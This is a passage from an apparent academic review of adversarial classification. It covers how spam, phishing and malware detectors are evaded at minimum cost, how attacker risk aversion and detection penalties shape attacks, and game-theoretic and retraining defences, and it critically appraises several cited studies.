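One of the detectors was a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The attack evaded it almost every time with only 5 to 10 added keywords, mostly by adding the same keyword repeatedly. An attacker who had to train a substitute detector on 100 files did only slightly worse. Support vector machines with curved boundaries were harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much harder still.

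The networks' advantage in the earlier curve came partly from a weakness in the search method. For many malicious files, the score was so flat that the search couldn't get started. When Biggio and colleagues added the pull towards innocent files, the attack evaded the networks much more often.

These detectors and files are now old, but later researchers have drawn curves of the same kind. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, used them to test a way of choosing a classifier's features. Designers normally keep the features that give the best accuracy on unaltered items, which may leave a classifier that an attacker can evade with fewer changes. Zhang and colleagues instead choose the set of features θ that maximises

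G(θ) + λ S(θ)

where G is accuracy on unaltered items and S is the average minimum number of changes needed for evasion. They build up the set one feature at a time, or start with all the features and remove them one at a time. Either way, they have to train a classifier and simulate attacks on it for every candidate, which makes the method slow.

The test of the new method used a 2007 collection of email, a linear filter and an attacker who could change up to 20 words. Filters built by the usual method and by the new one detected about the same amount of unaltered spam, but under attack the new filters detected significantly more at every budget. Even so, an attacker who knew only which words the filter used, and had to train a substitute filter on 500 messages, could evade detection almost every time by changing up to 20 words. A spammer with a gain of 20 and a cost of one unit per word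 would just break even after changing 20 words.

The results for PDF files varied more, and few of the improvements were statistically significant when the attacker knew the detector. The new method mostly kept keywords that were more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords can't reduce those counts, which makes it harder to pass off a malicious file as harmless. A designer could choose such keywords directly, without simulating any attacks.

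Zhang and colleagues also tested a popular shortcut for judging how hard a linear classifier is to evade, which is to measure how evenly it spreads its weights across features. If no feature counts for much, an attacker should have to change many of them. But across 200 classifiers, they found almost no correlation between evenness and the minimum number of changes needed for evasion, and they suggest this is because evenness doesn't take the data into account. For example, if two spam filters have the same weights but different thresholds, an attacker has to lower the same message's score by different amounts to get past them.

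### The minimum cost of disguising a phishing site

Allagan and colleagues avoid the problem of weak attacks by calculating each minimum exactly. They used a public collection of 11,055 websites, of which 4,898 were phishing sites. Each site has 30 features, each valued at −1 if typical of phishing, 0 if neutral and +1 if typical of a legitimate site. The attacker can only raise these values.

The cost of a change depends on how long it takes to have an effect, from 1 for a change made within a day to 4 for one that takes several weeks. The reason given is that phishing campaigns are short. In the cited research, the median campaign lasted less than 21 hours and 95% were over within 72 hours.

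| Type of feature | Examples | Cost of one level | Cost from −1 to +1, base schedule | Cost from −1 to +1, strict schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Link targets, security certificate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Intermediate | Length of domain registration | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of domain, traffic | 4 | 8 | Impossible |

Under the strict schedule, an infrastructure feature can still rise from −1 to 0 at a cost of 4, but it can never reach +1.

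Allagan and colleagues trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, which is linear, and three that combine many decision trees. They picked 300 phishing sites that all four detected, then ran uniform-cost search for each site and model up to a total cost of 18. Except in the last column, the table gives results for all 30 features under the base schedule.

| Model | Accuracy | Median minimum cost | Middle half of sites | Share of changes made to the three most-changed features | Sites that couldn't evade, 8 features and strict schedule |
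|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 1 to 2 | 96% | 0% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 84% | 18% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 2 | 89% | 17% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 2 to 3 | 82% | 19% |

A median of 2 means that half the sites could evade detection with a change such as raising a single surface feature from −1 to +1. For the gradient-boosted trees, the three most-changed features were where the page's links lead, its security certificate status and how it handles forms. A budget of 4 was enough for nearly every site. Limiting the attacker to 50 queries per site and a simpler search hardly helped the defender. At a change budget of 2, the share of sites still detected rose by at most 8 percentage points.

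The strict schedule made almost no difference when all 30 features were used, because the low-cost surface changes were still available. It mattered for a set of eight features, mostly about infrastructure but including the certificate. Nearly every evasion with this set began with a change to the certificate. Sites that already had a good certificate had no low-cost change left, and the sites that couldn't evade the tree-based models came from this group. The sites that could still evade did so at the same median cost of 2. Using only these eight features reduced the accuracy of the tree-based models to about 90%.

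### Whether cost or the choice of model matters more

Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the cost of changing features, not on the model's complexity. They support this with a proposition that holds for any classifier. If a share α of the detected sites can evade detection with one change at the lowest available cost, then at least a share α of the sites have a minimum evasion cost no higher than that. If α is at least one half, the median minimum evasion cost is no higher either.

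The proposition follows almost immediately from the definition of minimum evasion cost, and it takes α as given, although α could change with the choice of model. A different classifier could leave fewer sites within one low-cost change of passing, which would lower α. The proposition also does not explain the median of 2. With all 30 features, only 31% of the sites could pass at a cost of 1, well short of half.

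The models also differ more than their medians suggest. Most sites cost 1, 2 or 3 to disguise, so a modest improvement hardly changes the median. The area under the detection curve was about a fifth larger for random forests and XGBoost than for the other two models. With eight features and the strict schedule, the choice of model made a large difference. Between 17% and 19% of sites couldn't evade the tree-based models, but every site could evade logistic regression, even though the features and costs were the same.

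More importantly, Allagan and colleagues trained all four models only to be accurate on unaltered sites. The surface features are easy to change but also informative, so it isn't surprising that all four models relied on them. A model trained on altered sites might rely on them less. Tong and colleagues' PDF detectors became much harder to evade after retraining on simulated attacks, with no change to their features. The phishing results support only the narrower conclusion that a defender gains little by replacing one standard model with another if neither was trained with an attacker in mind.

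The data are another weakness, because the collection dates from 2015 and its features leave out signals that newer detectors use, such as a page's visual similarity to the site it imitates. The attacks also changed feature values directly, and nobody rebuilt the websites to check that they still worked. Allagan and colleagues argue that their attacker is weaker than a real one because he removes suspicious signs but never adds innocent ones. That would make the true costs lower than their estimates, but if some of the changes would break a real site, that would push the costs up.

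The costs are in units that Allagan and colleagues chose. The median stayed at 2 when they randomly varied every cost by up to 20%, and when they halved or doubled the infrastructure costs. But it rose in proportion to the surface costs, reaching 8 when those were four times as high. Whether a typical site is worth disguising therefore depends on the cost of surface changes relative to the phisher's gain, and the study doesn't express either in money.

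Adding up costs based on time is also questionable. A phisher who fixes his links and his forms on the same afternoon incurs a cost of two units, although the second change delays him no further. If his real constraint is a deadline, such as a campaign that ends in three days, he can make every change that fits into that time and none that takes longer. Neither a cost budget nor a step limit represents this well. The strict schedule comes closer, because it rules out some of the slow changes.

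## Attackers who fear being detected

When a filter blocks a spammer's message, he has wasted his edits and missed a sale. His mail provider may also close his account. Similarly, an app store may ban a developer whose app contains malware, and a bank may cancel the stolen card that a fraudster was using. This further loss is the detection penalty, L.

Detection is also often uncertain. The attacker may not know the threshold, or a human reviewer may look at some of the items that pass. If p is the probability of detection and G is what a successful attack earns, his expected payoff is

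(1 − p)G − pL − c

where c is the manipulation cost, which he pays either way. A failed attack with no penalty counts as 0. Collecting the terms in p gives

G − p(G + L) − c

so a disguise that lowers p by d is worth d(G + L). With a gain of 10 and no penalty, lowering p by 0.15 is worth 1.5. With a penalty of 10, it is worth 3.

### Disguise, deterrence and the size of the penalty

In the four-edit message, the spammer can lower the score by 5 at a cost of 4, or by 6 at a cost of 6. Suppose he isn't sure of the threshold, but puts the chance of detection at 25% if he lowers the score by 5 and at 10% if he lowers it by 6. Further edits wouldn't help, and a successful message earns 10.

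| Penalty | Payoff from lowering the score by 5 | Payoff from lowering it by 6 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3 | Lower it by 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | Lower it by 6 |
| 40 | −6.5 | −1 | Send nothing |

The extra point costs 2, so it is worthwhile when 0.15 × (10 + L) exceeds 2, meaning when the penalty L is above about 3.3. Above a penalty of 30, even the better-disguised message loses money on average, so the spammer does best to send nothing.

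The attacker in Dalvi and colleagues' model must send a message, so even at a penalty of 40 he would send the better-disguised one and accept an average loss of 1. Raising the penalty in such a model can only lead to more disguise, but if the attacker can abstain, a higher penalty can also deter him from sending anything.

The penalty also matters before the real attack, because sending many test messages can itself look anomalous, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues point out in *The security of machine learning* (2010). An attacker with a valuable account to lose may therefore test less and start the real attack less certain of p.

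### A bold attack and a mild one

An attacker can also reduce his risk by attempting less. Suppose a bold attack earns 10 and has a 30% chance of detection, while a mild one earns 5 and has a 5% chance. Neither costs anything to prepare, and capture costs 5. The average payoffs are

bold: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5

mild: 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5

A risk-neutral attacker, who cares only about his average payoff, chooses the bold attack. He switches to the mild one if the penalty for capture exceeds 9.

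A risk-averse attacker prefers a certain payoff to a gamble with the same average. Economists represent this preference with a concave utility function, which rises less and less steeply as the payoff grows, so losing 5 hurts him more than gaining 5 pleases him. A common choice is

u(w) = −exp(−rw)

where w is the payoff and a larger r means stronger risk aversion. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the certain payoff that he would accept in its place. For this utility function it is

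−(1/r) ln E[exp(−rw)]

With r = 0.2, the two attacks are worth

bold: −5 ln(0.7e⁻² + 0.3e) ≈ 0.5

mild: −5 ln(0.95e⁻¹ + 0.05e) ≈ 3.6

so he chooses the mild one. A manipulation cost, which he pays whatever happens, simply comes off the certainty equivalent. His risk aversion affects only the uncertain part of the payoff.

At these stakes, r = 0.2 is strong risk aversion. Such an attacker would give up 6.6 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses him 10. But he prefers the mild attack even at much weaker risk aversion, whenever r is above about 0.044. At r = 0.044, he would give up only 2.1 to avoid the same coin toss.

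The table shows what each attacker does as the penalty rises.

| Attacker | Bold attack | Mild attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Penalty below 9 | 9 to 95 | Above 95 |
| Risk-averse, r = 0.2 | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 12.8 | Above 12.8 |

Someone who sees a mild attack can't tell from the attack alone why the attacker held back. A risk-neutral attacker who would lose 20 if caught chooses the mild attack. An attacker with r = 0.3 who would lose nothing beyond the failed attempt also chooses it, because he values the mild attack at 4.5 and the bold one at 3.6. A mistaken belief about the chance of detection could lead to the same choice. With a penalty of 5, a risk-neutral attacker prefers the mild attack if he thinks the bold one has more than a 37% chance of being detected.

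### Why the reason for caution matters

A defender may be able to choose between catching more attacks and punishing them more heavily. Suppose the defender halves the chance of detecting the bold attack, from 30% to 15%, and raises the penalty from 5 to 20. The average payoff is still 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5, so a risk-neutral attacker is as willing to attack as before. For the risk-averse attacker with r = 0.2, the certainty equivalent drops from 0.5 to −10.6.

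Against risk-averse attackers, a filter could flag less and rely on harsher penalties, which would also reduce the number of false positives. But each remaining false positive would do more harm. For example, a provider that permanently closes flagged accounts will sometimes close an innocent customer's account.

Risk-averse attackers can counter this by dividing the attack into smaller ones. Suppose the attacker with r = 0.2 spreads the bold attack over ten unconnected accounts, each of which earns 1 or loses 0.5. The average total is still 5.5, but the certainty equivalent rises from 0.5 to 5.0. A mild attack divided in the same way is worth 4.4, so he now prefers the bold one. Dividing the attack doesn't help a risk-neutral attacker who faces a total penalty of 20, because his average payoffs stay the same and he still prefers the mild attack.

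Spreading an attack over ten accounts reduces the attacker's risk only if the accounts are unconnected. If the provider can trace one to the others, the attacker loses all ten at once, so he is again taking a single large gamble. A bulk spammer with thousands of unconnected, disposable accounts should therefore act as if he were nearly risk-neutral, even if he dislikes risk. Risk aversion can have more effect on the behaviour of an intruder who has access to one valuable network and no easy way to replace it.

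### Risk aversion without a penalty

Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis (2021), in *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem*, model risk aversion on its own, with no penalty for detection. Their attacker chooses between ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and a keylogger, which records keystrokes that may include passwords. An attack of value v gives him utility u(v) if it goes unnoticed and zero if it is detected, so his expected utility is (1 − p)u(v), where p is the probability of detection.

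To estimate p, the researchers ran malware on a small network with a camera and an infected router. Three detectors monitored the router's system calls, its network traffic, or both. By their calculations, ransomware escapes detection 0.26% of the time and the keylogger 6.12%. A risk-neutral attacker should therefore choose ransomware only if it is worth at least about 24 times as much as the keylogger.

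Galinkin and colleagues set the keylogger's value at 1 and used an exponential utility function. Ransomware must be worth 64 times as much as the keylogger to a risk-averse attacker with a coefficient of 0.04, but only about 17 times as much to a risk-seeking attacker with a coefficient of −0.04.

The figure of 64 depends heavily on the attacker's risk-aversion coefficient. Exponential utility levels off as the payoff grows, so with a coefficient of 0.04 even an infinite ransom has a utility of only 25. At 0.044, the limit is so low that no ransom would persuade him to choose ransomware. A small error in measuring the coefficient could therefore make a condition that is hard to meet look impossible, or the reverse.

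The detector that used both kinds of data was then tested against aggressive and stealthy versions of both programs. The aggressive ransomware sent data every 2 seconds and the stealthy version every 45 seconds, but slowing down gained the attacker practically nothing, as the detection rate fell only from 99.958% to 99.956%. The stealthy keylogger did slightly better than the aggressive one, with a detection rate of 99.72% instead of 100%.

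Galinkin and colleagues conclude that risk-seeking attackers benefit more from high-risk, high-reward attacks. Their main evidence is that the aggressive ransomware gave the risk-seeking attacker a utility of 3.67 (in thousandths) and the risk-averse one 2.72. But both attackers used the same program, with the same value of 7.5 and the same chance of escape. The difference comes entirely from their utility functions, whose outputs have no common unit. The value of 7.5 is also an assumption, since it is the ratio of the program's speed to the default speed.

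### A penalty without risk aversion

The attacker in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) is risk-neutral but pays a penalty. From an attack v he receives

R(v) − c_d if the classifier flags it, and R(v) if it doesn't.

R(v) is the reward, which is lower for a more heavily disguised attack if the disguise makes it less effective. Dritsoula and colleagues interpret the penalty c_d, which corresponds to L, as the income the attacker loses from future attacks once the defender has exposed him.

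The defender doesn't know whether a given user is an attacker. The defender gains c_d for flagging an attacker and loses c_fa for flagging an innocent user. The attacker and defender choose at the same time, and each knows the other's payoffs.

In most cases no fixed classifier is stable. If the defender flags every action whose reward to the attacker is above some level, the attacker picks the most rewarding action that isn't flagged. The defender then wants to flag that action and stop flagging the more rewarding ones, because only innocent users now take them. Once the defender stops flagging them, the attacker returns to them. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both choose at random.

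An attacker who chooses at random among several attacks must expect the same payoff from each, because otherwise he would drop the worse ones. If p(v) is the probability of detection, then

R(v) − c_d × p(v) = K

for every attack he uses, where K is a constant. An attack that earns 12 more than another must therefore have a probability of detection that is higher by 12/c_d.

The defender must be indifferent too. Let q be the probability that a user is an attacker, α(v) the share of attackers who choose v, and P(v) the share of innocent users who happen to behave in the same way. Flagging v gains qα(v)c_d and costs (1 − q)P(v)c_fa. If the defender flags v only some of the time, these must be equal, so

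α(v) = [(1 − q)/q] × (c_fa/c_d) × P(v)

The attacker uses each of his chosen attacks in proportion to how often innocent users behave the same way. The defender would always flag an attack he used more often than this, and would never flag one he used less often. He ignores attacks with low rewards because he can earn more from others without any risk.

To produce the right detection probabilities, the defender draws a threshold at random and flags every attack whose reward reaches it. If the possible rewards in increasing order are r₁, r₂ and so on, the threshold rᵢ gets a probability of

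(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d

except at the ends of the range. This is the additional chance of detection that cancels out the additional reward. With n possible attacks there are 2ⁿ possible classifiers, but Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only the n + 1 that apply a threshold to the reward. The boundary therefore depends on what the attacker wants, whereas logistic regression draws a straight boundary regardless.

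### How often the defender catches anyone

In one of their numerical examples, a user can access a server up to 100 times, and an attacker earns 1 per access. Innocent users make 20 accesses on average, following a binomial distribution. One user in five is an attacker, the penalty is 120, and a false alarm costs 140. The formulas give these results:

| Accesses | Share of innocent users | Share of attackers | Chance of detection | Attacker's average payoff |
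|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| 23 | 7.2% | 11.8% | 0% | 23 |
| 25 | 4.4% | 20.5% | 1.7% | 23 |
| 30 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 23 |
| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 64% | 23 |

The classifier's benefit comes almost entirely from deterring attacks, so its detection rate understates its value. The defender detects only about 2% of attacks overall, but attackers average between 25 and 26 accesses with the classifier in place, compared with the 100 each would make without it.

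Doubling the detection penalty to 240 lowers the attacker's average payoff only from 23 to 21, because he already behaves much like an innocent user. He does better when false alarms do the defender more harm, because the defender then flags less often. If the reward per access were much larger than the penalty, he would attack at full strength every time and accept certain detection.

In equilibrium, the defender lets 36% of users with 100 accesses go, although innocent users practically never make that many. Dritsoula and colleagues call this somewhat counter-intuitive. It arises because attackers almost never make 100 accesses either, so the defender's response hardly affects either side's average payoff. Randomizing matters where the access counts of attackers and innocent users overlap. In practice, the defender could always flag anyone with 40 or more accesses, since only about four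 innocent users in a million reach that number and no attacker would gain from the change.

In this game, it is also hard to infer an attacker's attitude to risk from his behaviour, because the formula for α(v) contains the defender's gains and losses but not the attacker's utility function. If the attacker became risk-averse and the defender adjusted, the attacker would use each attack exactly as often as before, and only the defender's behaviour would change. A risk-averse attacker with r = 0.02 would find 100 accesses no better than 23 safe ones once the chance of detection reached 37%, compared with 64% for a risk-neutral attacker.

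In another experiment, Dritsoula and colleagues gave the defender a second feature. The attacker could access a valuable server up to twice and look for other targets by connecting to many ports. His reward for this scan was 4.1 with many failed connections and 2 with few. The defender did better by secretly using the connection failures as a feature, but most of this advantage disappeared once the attacker knew. The attacker could respond only by changing how often he accessed the server, because a quieter scan would have reduced his reward by 2.1 and the penalty for capture was only 1.

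### Attacks that earn nothing once detected

In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the attacker keeps his reward even when the defender detects him. They give fake news and malicious apps as examples, since a publisher or developer will already have made some money by the time a platform acts. They say spam doesn't fit, because the user never sees a blocked message and the spammer earns nothing from it.

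The penalty in their model is also the same for every attack. They note that fines for tax fraud, for instance, depend on the amount involved, and they expect that their approach could be extended to penalties that vary. Blocked spam can be treated as a case of this kind, because losing the reward is equivalent to keeping it and paying a penalty of the same size. The full penalty is then R(v) + L, and the attacker is indifferent when

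p(v) = [R(v) − K] / [R(v) + L]

With L = 0 and K = 23, the defender must detect an attack worth 46 with probability 50% and one worth 100 with probability 77%. This probability still rises with the reward, so random thresholds on the reward would still work if the defender gains whatever the attacker loses. But the defender gains more from blocking more rewarding attacks, so the attacker uses them less often relative to the innocent distribution, rather than copying that distribution in fixed proportion.

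A mail provider's gain from blocking a message is unlikely to equal the spammer's loss, however, since even spam that sells nothing annoys users.

### Cautious or risk-averse

Among evasive adversaries such as spammers, Hirota uses the terms "cautious" or "risk-averse" for those who moderate their attacks because detection would do them comparatively great harm.

"Cautious" fits Hirota's description, but "risk-averse" may not. In the example with r = 0.2, losing 5 lowers the attacker's utility about twice as much as gaining 10 raises it, so detection brings him a comparatively large disutility. Detection also brings a comparatively large disutility to a risk-neutral attacker who would lose 20 if caught. This second attacker chooses the mild attack because it has the higher average payoff, and he would accept any other gamble that was profitable on average. Hirota's description covers both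 attackers, but only the first is risk-averse. The confusion doesn't affect Hirota's results, which concern a different kind of adversary.

Hirota cites Barreno and colleagues for the label, but they classify attacks by the attacker's influence over the training data, his goal and how specific his target is, not by his attitude to risk.

Qian, Haskell and Tambe write in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* that earlier models of physical security assumed risk-neutral attackers, although extensive studies show that some, such as terrorist groups, are risk-averse. This is weak evidence about spammers, because a terrorist group may risk its members and long preparation on a single operation, while a spammer can send the next batch from another account.

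Galinkin and colleagues treat cybercriminals as risk-seeking because they want quick profits. They treat advanced persistent threats, which are patient and stealthy intruders, as risk-averse. These attitudes are assumed rather than measured, and differences in what attackers lose when detected could explain the same behaviour. An intruder who has spent a long time getting into a network loses all of that work, while a criminal who sends ransomware to thousands of strangers loses one attempt.

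Better evidence would come from watching how attackers respond when the penalty changes but the chance of detection doesn't. A provider could, for example, vary the length of account suspensions. In the bold-and-mild example, the risk-averse attacker gives up at a penalty of 12.8 and the risk-neutral one at 95. The provider would still need to know what the attackers earn and how likely they think detection is.

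A defender without such data can assume that the attacker is risk-neutral. Any penalty that makes an attack unprofitable on average will also deter a risk-averse attacker, though it may not deter one who enjoys the risk.

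## Classifiers designed for an attacker whose payoff is known

A defender who knows the attacker's gain and costs can predict how the attacker will edit each message and design the classifier to account for those edits. Dalvi and colleagues did this for naive Bayes. They assume the spammer makes the lowest-cost edits that get a message past the original naive Bayes filter, provided these cost less than he gains. They also assume he doesn't know the defender has replaced that filter.

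### Adding up the possible originals

For each message x′ that arrives, the plain filter compares how often spam and innocent mail produce it. Editing doesn't affect the estimate for innocent mail. It does make the estimate for spam wrong, because some of the spam that arrives as x′ began as a different message. The aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the originals that the spammer would have turned into x′:

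P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x with A(x) = x′

Here A(x) is the message the attacker sends in place of x. If he would leave x′ unchanged, x′ counts as one of the originals.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a bland message makes up one in 10,000 innocent messages. Unedited spam takes this form once in a million, so the plain filter calculates the odds of spam as 0.01. But the message is also the lowest-cost disguise for three other messages, each of which makes up one in 1,000 spam messages. The aware filter therefore calculates odds of about 30. It flags the message if a false positive has a cost of 10, which requires odds of 5.5, but not if the cost is 100, which requires odds of 50.5.

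Algorithm 3 in the paper has a misprint in the line that calculates the utility of flagging a message. It uses U_C(−,+), the utility of passing spam, where equation 4 requires U_C(+,−), the utility of flagging innocent mail. As printed, the algorithm would treat a false positive as no worse than a missed spam and flag any message more likely than not to be spam. The experiments presumably used the correct term, since the aware filter missed 71 more padded messages when the false-positive penalty rose from 10 to 1,000.

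The filter can't check every possible original, so Dalvi and colleagues work backwards from the message that arrived, x′. A spammer who minimises cost makes no unnecessary edits, so undoing any one of them must make the plain filter classify the message as spam again. This rules out most candidates. They also prove, assuming the triangle inequality, that if x′ is the minimum-cost disguise for some original, it is also the minimum-cost disguise for every partly edited version of that original. In the experiments they counted only the originals one edit away from x′. This underestimates the total, but it worked well and took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

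### What the aware filter caught

The table shows the results on Ling-Spam, which has 481 spam messages and 2,412 innocent ones, with a false-positive penalty of 10.

| What the spammer does | Spam missed, plain filter | Spam missed, aware filter | Innocent mail flagged, plain | Innocent mail flagged, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not reported | 2 | Not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
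| Adds words, paying by the character | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Swaps synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

The aware filter did about as well against added words as the plain filter does on unedited messages. Synonym swaps were harder to undo, and at a penalty of 1,000 the aware filter missed 229 of the messages with swapped synonyms.

The aware filter also flagged fewer innocent messages. A message that looks like spam but could have been profitably disguised is probably innocent, because a spammer would have disguised it.

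This inference is risky because a spammer who doesn't edit his messages benefits from it. The plain filter flagged 387 of the unaltered spam messages, and the word-adding spammer could disguise every one of them at a cost below his gain. For each of these the formula sets P_A(x′ | spam) to zero, so the aware filter would pass all 387 if they arrived unedited. A spammer who knows about the aware filter can also get past it by adding a word or two more than he needs. Undoing any single edit then no longer pushes the message over the plain threshold, so the filter finds no disguised originals and falls back on its plain estimate. With a gain of 20 and a cost of 1 per word, he can often add the extra words and still gain more than he spends.

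A defender could fix the first weakness by running both filters and flagging whatever either one flags, but would then have the plain filter's two false positives. To fix the second, the defender needs to model how the spammer responds to the aware filter itself.

### Why repeated play went in circles

Dalvi and colleagues had the two sides respond to each other repeatedly in the word-adding scenario. In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes filter on the current filter's classifications and adds words to his messages to get past it. The defender responds with a new aware filter, and the next round starts with a naive Bayes filter trained only on the latest messages and classifications. The aware filter outperformed the plain one in every round, but play never settled, and the defender's average utility alternated between two values.

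Suppose that "meeting" is the most innocent word in the first round. Spammers add it to all their messages, so it becomes common in spam and the next filter no longer counts it as innocent. Spammers then switch to "agenda". "Meeting" again appears mostly in legitimate mail, so a filter trained on that round's messages counts it as innocent, and spammers return to it. The cycle repeats because each side responds only to the other's last move, and each new filter is trained without the messages from earlier rounds.

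An equilibrium would end the cycle, but finding one is hard. Dalvi and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that an equilibrium always exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible. Even then, finding it requires the probability of every possible message. Five yes/no features give only 32 possible messages, but there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to classify them.

### Committing to a classifier first

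A defender can avoid repeatedly reacting to the spammer by choosing a classifier that anticipates the spammer's response and then sticking to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a choice and the follower sees it and plays his best response.

Lowering the threshold by one point deters the spammer with the four-edit message just as effectively as a one-point review band does. His minimum evasion cost rises from 4 to 6, which exceeds his gain of 5, so he leaves the message unchanged and the filter blocks it. However, the filter also blocks any innocent mail that scores in that one-point range.

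The lower threshold stops the spammer from editing only if he expects it to stay. Once he has stopped, the defender will be tempted to restore the old threshold, which would block the unedited message just as well and flag fewer legitimate messages, but the spammer would then start editing again. The same temptation makes most fixed classifiers unstable in Dritsoula and colleagues' game, where both sides choose at the same time.

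Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, reverse the order. The attacker moves first by choosing one transformation T for all his items, and the classifier then adapts to what it sees. This suits a filter that retrains faster than a spammer can redesign his campaign. Each malicious item that passes earns him

g − a × (total change to its features)

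where g is its value unaltered and a is the manipulation cost per unit of change. He picks the transformation with the highest average profit, knowing that the defender will respond with the classifier that minimises the cost of its errors. No formula gives the answer, so Kantarcioglu and colleagues estimated the profit of each transformation from random samples and searched for the best one with simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

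The simulated items have six numerical features, and the attacker is limited to linear transformations. The table gives the attacker's average profit per item when g = 1.

| Cost of a false positive relative to a missed item | No transformation | a = 0 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.495 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.843 | 0.316 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.610 | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.623 |

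In the first two columns of results, the profit equals the share of malicious items that pass. When changes are free and false positives are ten times as bad as misses, the defender passes 98% of malicious items. With a cost of 0.2 per unit, the attacker does little better than if he had changed nothing. The simulation doesn't show where between 0 and 0.2 the profit drops, and a random search may have missed some profitable transformations.

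Kantarcioglu and colleagues propose choosing a classifier's features by how well they perform at this equilibrium, rather than on unaltered data, as is usual. Zhang and colleagues' feature selection counts how many changes an attacker would need, whereas an equilibrium calculation also accounts for whether those changes would be worth making. Kantarcioglu and colleagues didn't test their proposal in these simulations, but they cite spam in 2005 as support, when checking senders' network addresses and blocking mail sent directly from home computers reduced spam's share of all email. Both measures are expensive for a spammer to get around, while words are easy to change. The example fits the model, but it involves no equilibrium calculation, and anyone who knew that addresses were harder to change than words could have reached the same conclusion.

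### Solving for the best classifier to commit to

To find the best classifier to commit to, Li and Vorobeychik put the attacker's response inside the training problem. They choose the weights w of a linear filter to solve

min over w of α Σ loss(x) + (1 − α) Σ loss(F(x; w)) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The first sum runs over the innocent training items and the second over the malicious ones. F(x; w) is what the attacker sends in place of x when the filter uses weights w. It is the lowest-cost version he can find that passes the filter, within a cost budget and a limit on test messages, or x itself if he finds none. The constant α sets the relative importance of the two kinds of error. The last term pushes weights towards zero, so the filter drops features that do too little to reduce those errors.

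F is hard to optimize because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in one weight can make an attacker switch to a completely different altered message, so methods that improve the weights gradually don't work. Li and Vorobeychik turn the problem into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. They list the possible altered messages and use a 0-or-1 variable to mark which one each attacker sends. Constraints ensure that each attacker sends the lowest-cost version that passes the classifier.

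The full list of attacks would be too long, so they start with a few random attacks and solve for the best filter. They then work out how each attacker would respond to it, add those responses to the list and solve again, repeating this until no new attack appears. They also sort the malicious items into 100 clusters and model one attacker per cluster. In their tests, 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the lowest error with a much shorter running time.

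The resulting filters beat an ordinary support vector machine and two versions of an earlier commitment game on all three datasets. When the attacker could send more test messages, the best filter used more features. But in the main comparisons he could send only 5 or 10, while Lowd and Meek's search typically needed thousands, so these results provide little evidence of how the filters would perform against a patient spammer.

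Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, solve the same problem for a wider range of attackers whose features are all yes/no. Earlier methods for commitment games needed features that could take any value, which doesn't suit a filter that records whether a word is present. Others assumed an attacker who wants to maximise the defender's loss. In the 2018 version, the attacker minimises

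β × r(score) + η × manipulation cost

where r rises, or at least never falls, with the score. Setting β to 0 and requiring the item to pass gives the attacker who minimises his cost within a budget. Setting β and η to 1 gives one who also values looking more innocent. The cost can be any function, including one that makes swapping synonyms free.

The exact method is slow and works only for linear filters. Li and Vorobeychik say it can handle dozens of features, and Li and colleagues put the limit at 10 to 30, whereas Lowd and Meek's filters had 290,000 features.

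### Retraining on simulated attacks

Li and colleagues' retraining method approximately solves the same problem for much larger filters. It trains a classifier, works out how each attacker would evade it, adds the altered items to the training data labelled as malicious, and retrains, repeating until the attackers produce nothing new. In the experiments, this took 5 to 20 rounds, and the method handled thousands of features. It works with any learning algorithm because it changes only the training data.

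The training set keeps every altered item from every round. In the earlier example, "meeting" would remain suspicious after spammers switched to "agenda", so the filter couldn't enter Dalvi and colleagues' cycle. If there are finitely many possible messages, the process must eventually end.

At that point, the training set contains each attacker's original message, all his earlier disguises, and the message he would send now. Each item adds zero or more to the training loss, so the total is at least as large as the loss the attackers can actually cause. A low training loss therefore guarantees a low loss under attack, but the loss under attack can be low even when the training loss is high. One spam message may have twenty disguises in the training set, of which the spammer will send only one, so the filter may block legitimate mail to catch disguises that nobody will use. Removing some of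 them to restore the balance would void the guarantee.

The guarantee also assumes that the simulated attacker always finds his best evasion. Li and colleagues use a search that improves one feature at a time from several random starting points, and they calculate how much the guarantee weakens when the search fails. If it misses the best evasion 1% of the time and there are 1,000 malicious items, the guarantee weakens by about 19 misclassified items, at 95% confidence.

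On Enron emails with 30 yes/no features, retraining came close to the exact method and ran much faster. On unaltered handwritten digits, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than ordinary ones and were sometimes better. Retraining also remained effective when the defender had the wrong cost function, for example one that didn't account for how easily the attacker could substitute words. But in that test, both the attacks and the retraining used simulated changes to feature values. When Berger and colleagues tried a similar method on real disguised Android apps, it sometimes made the detector worse.

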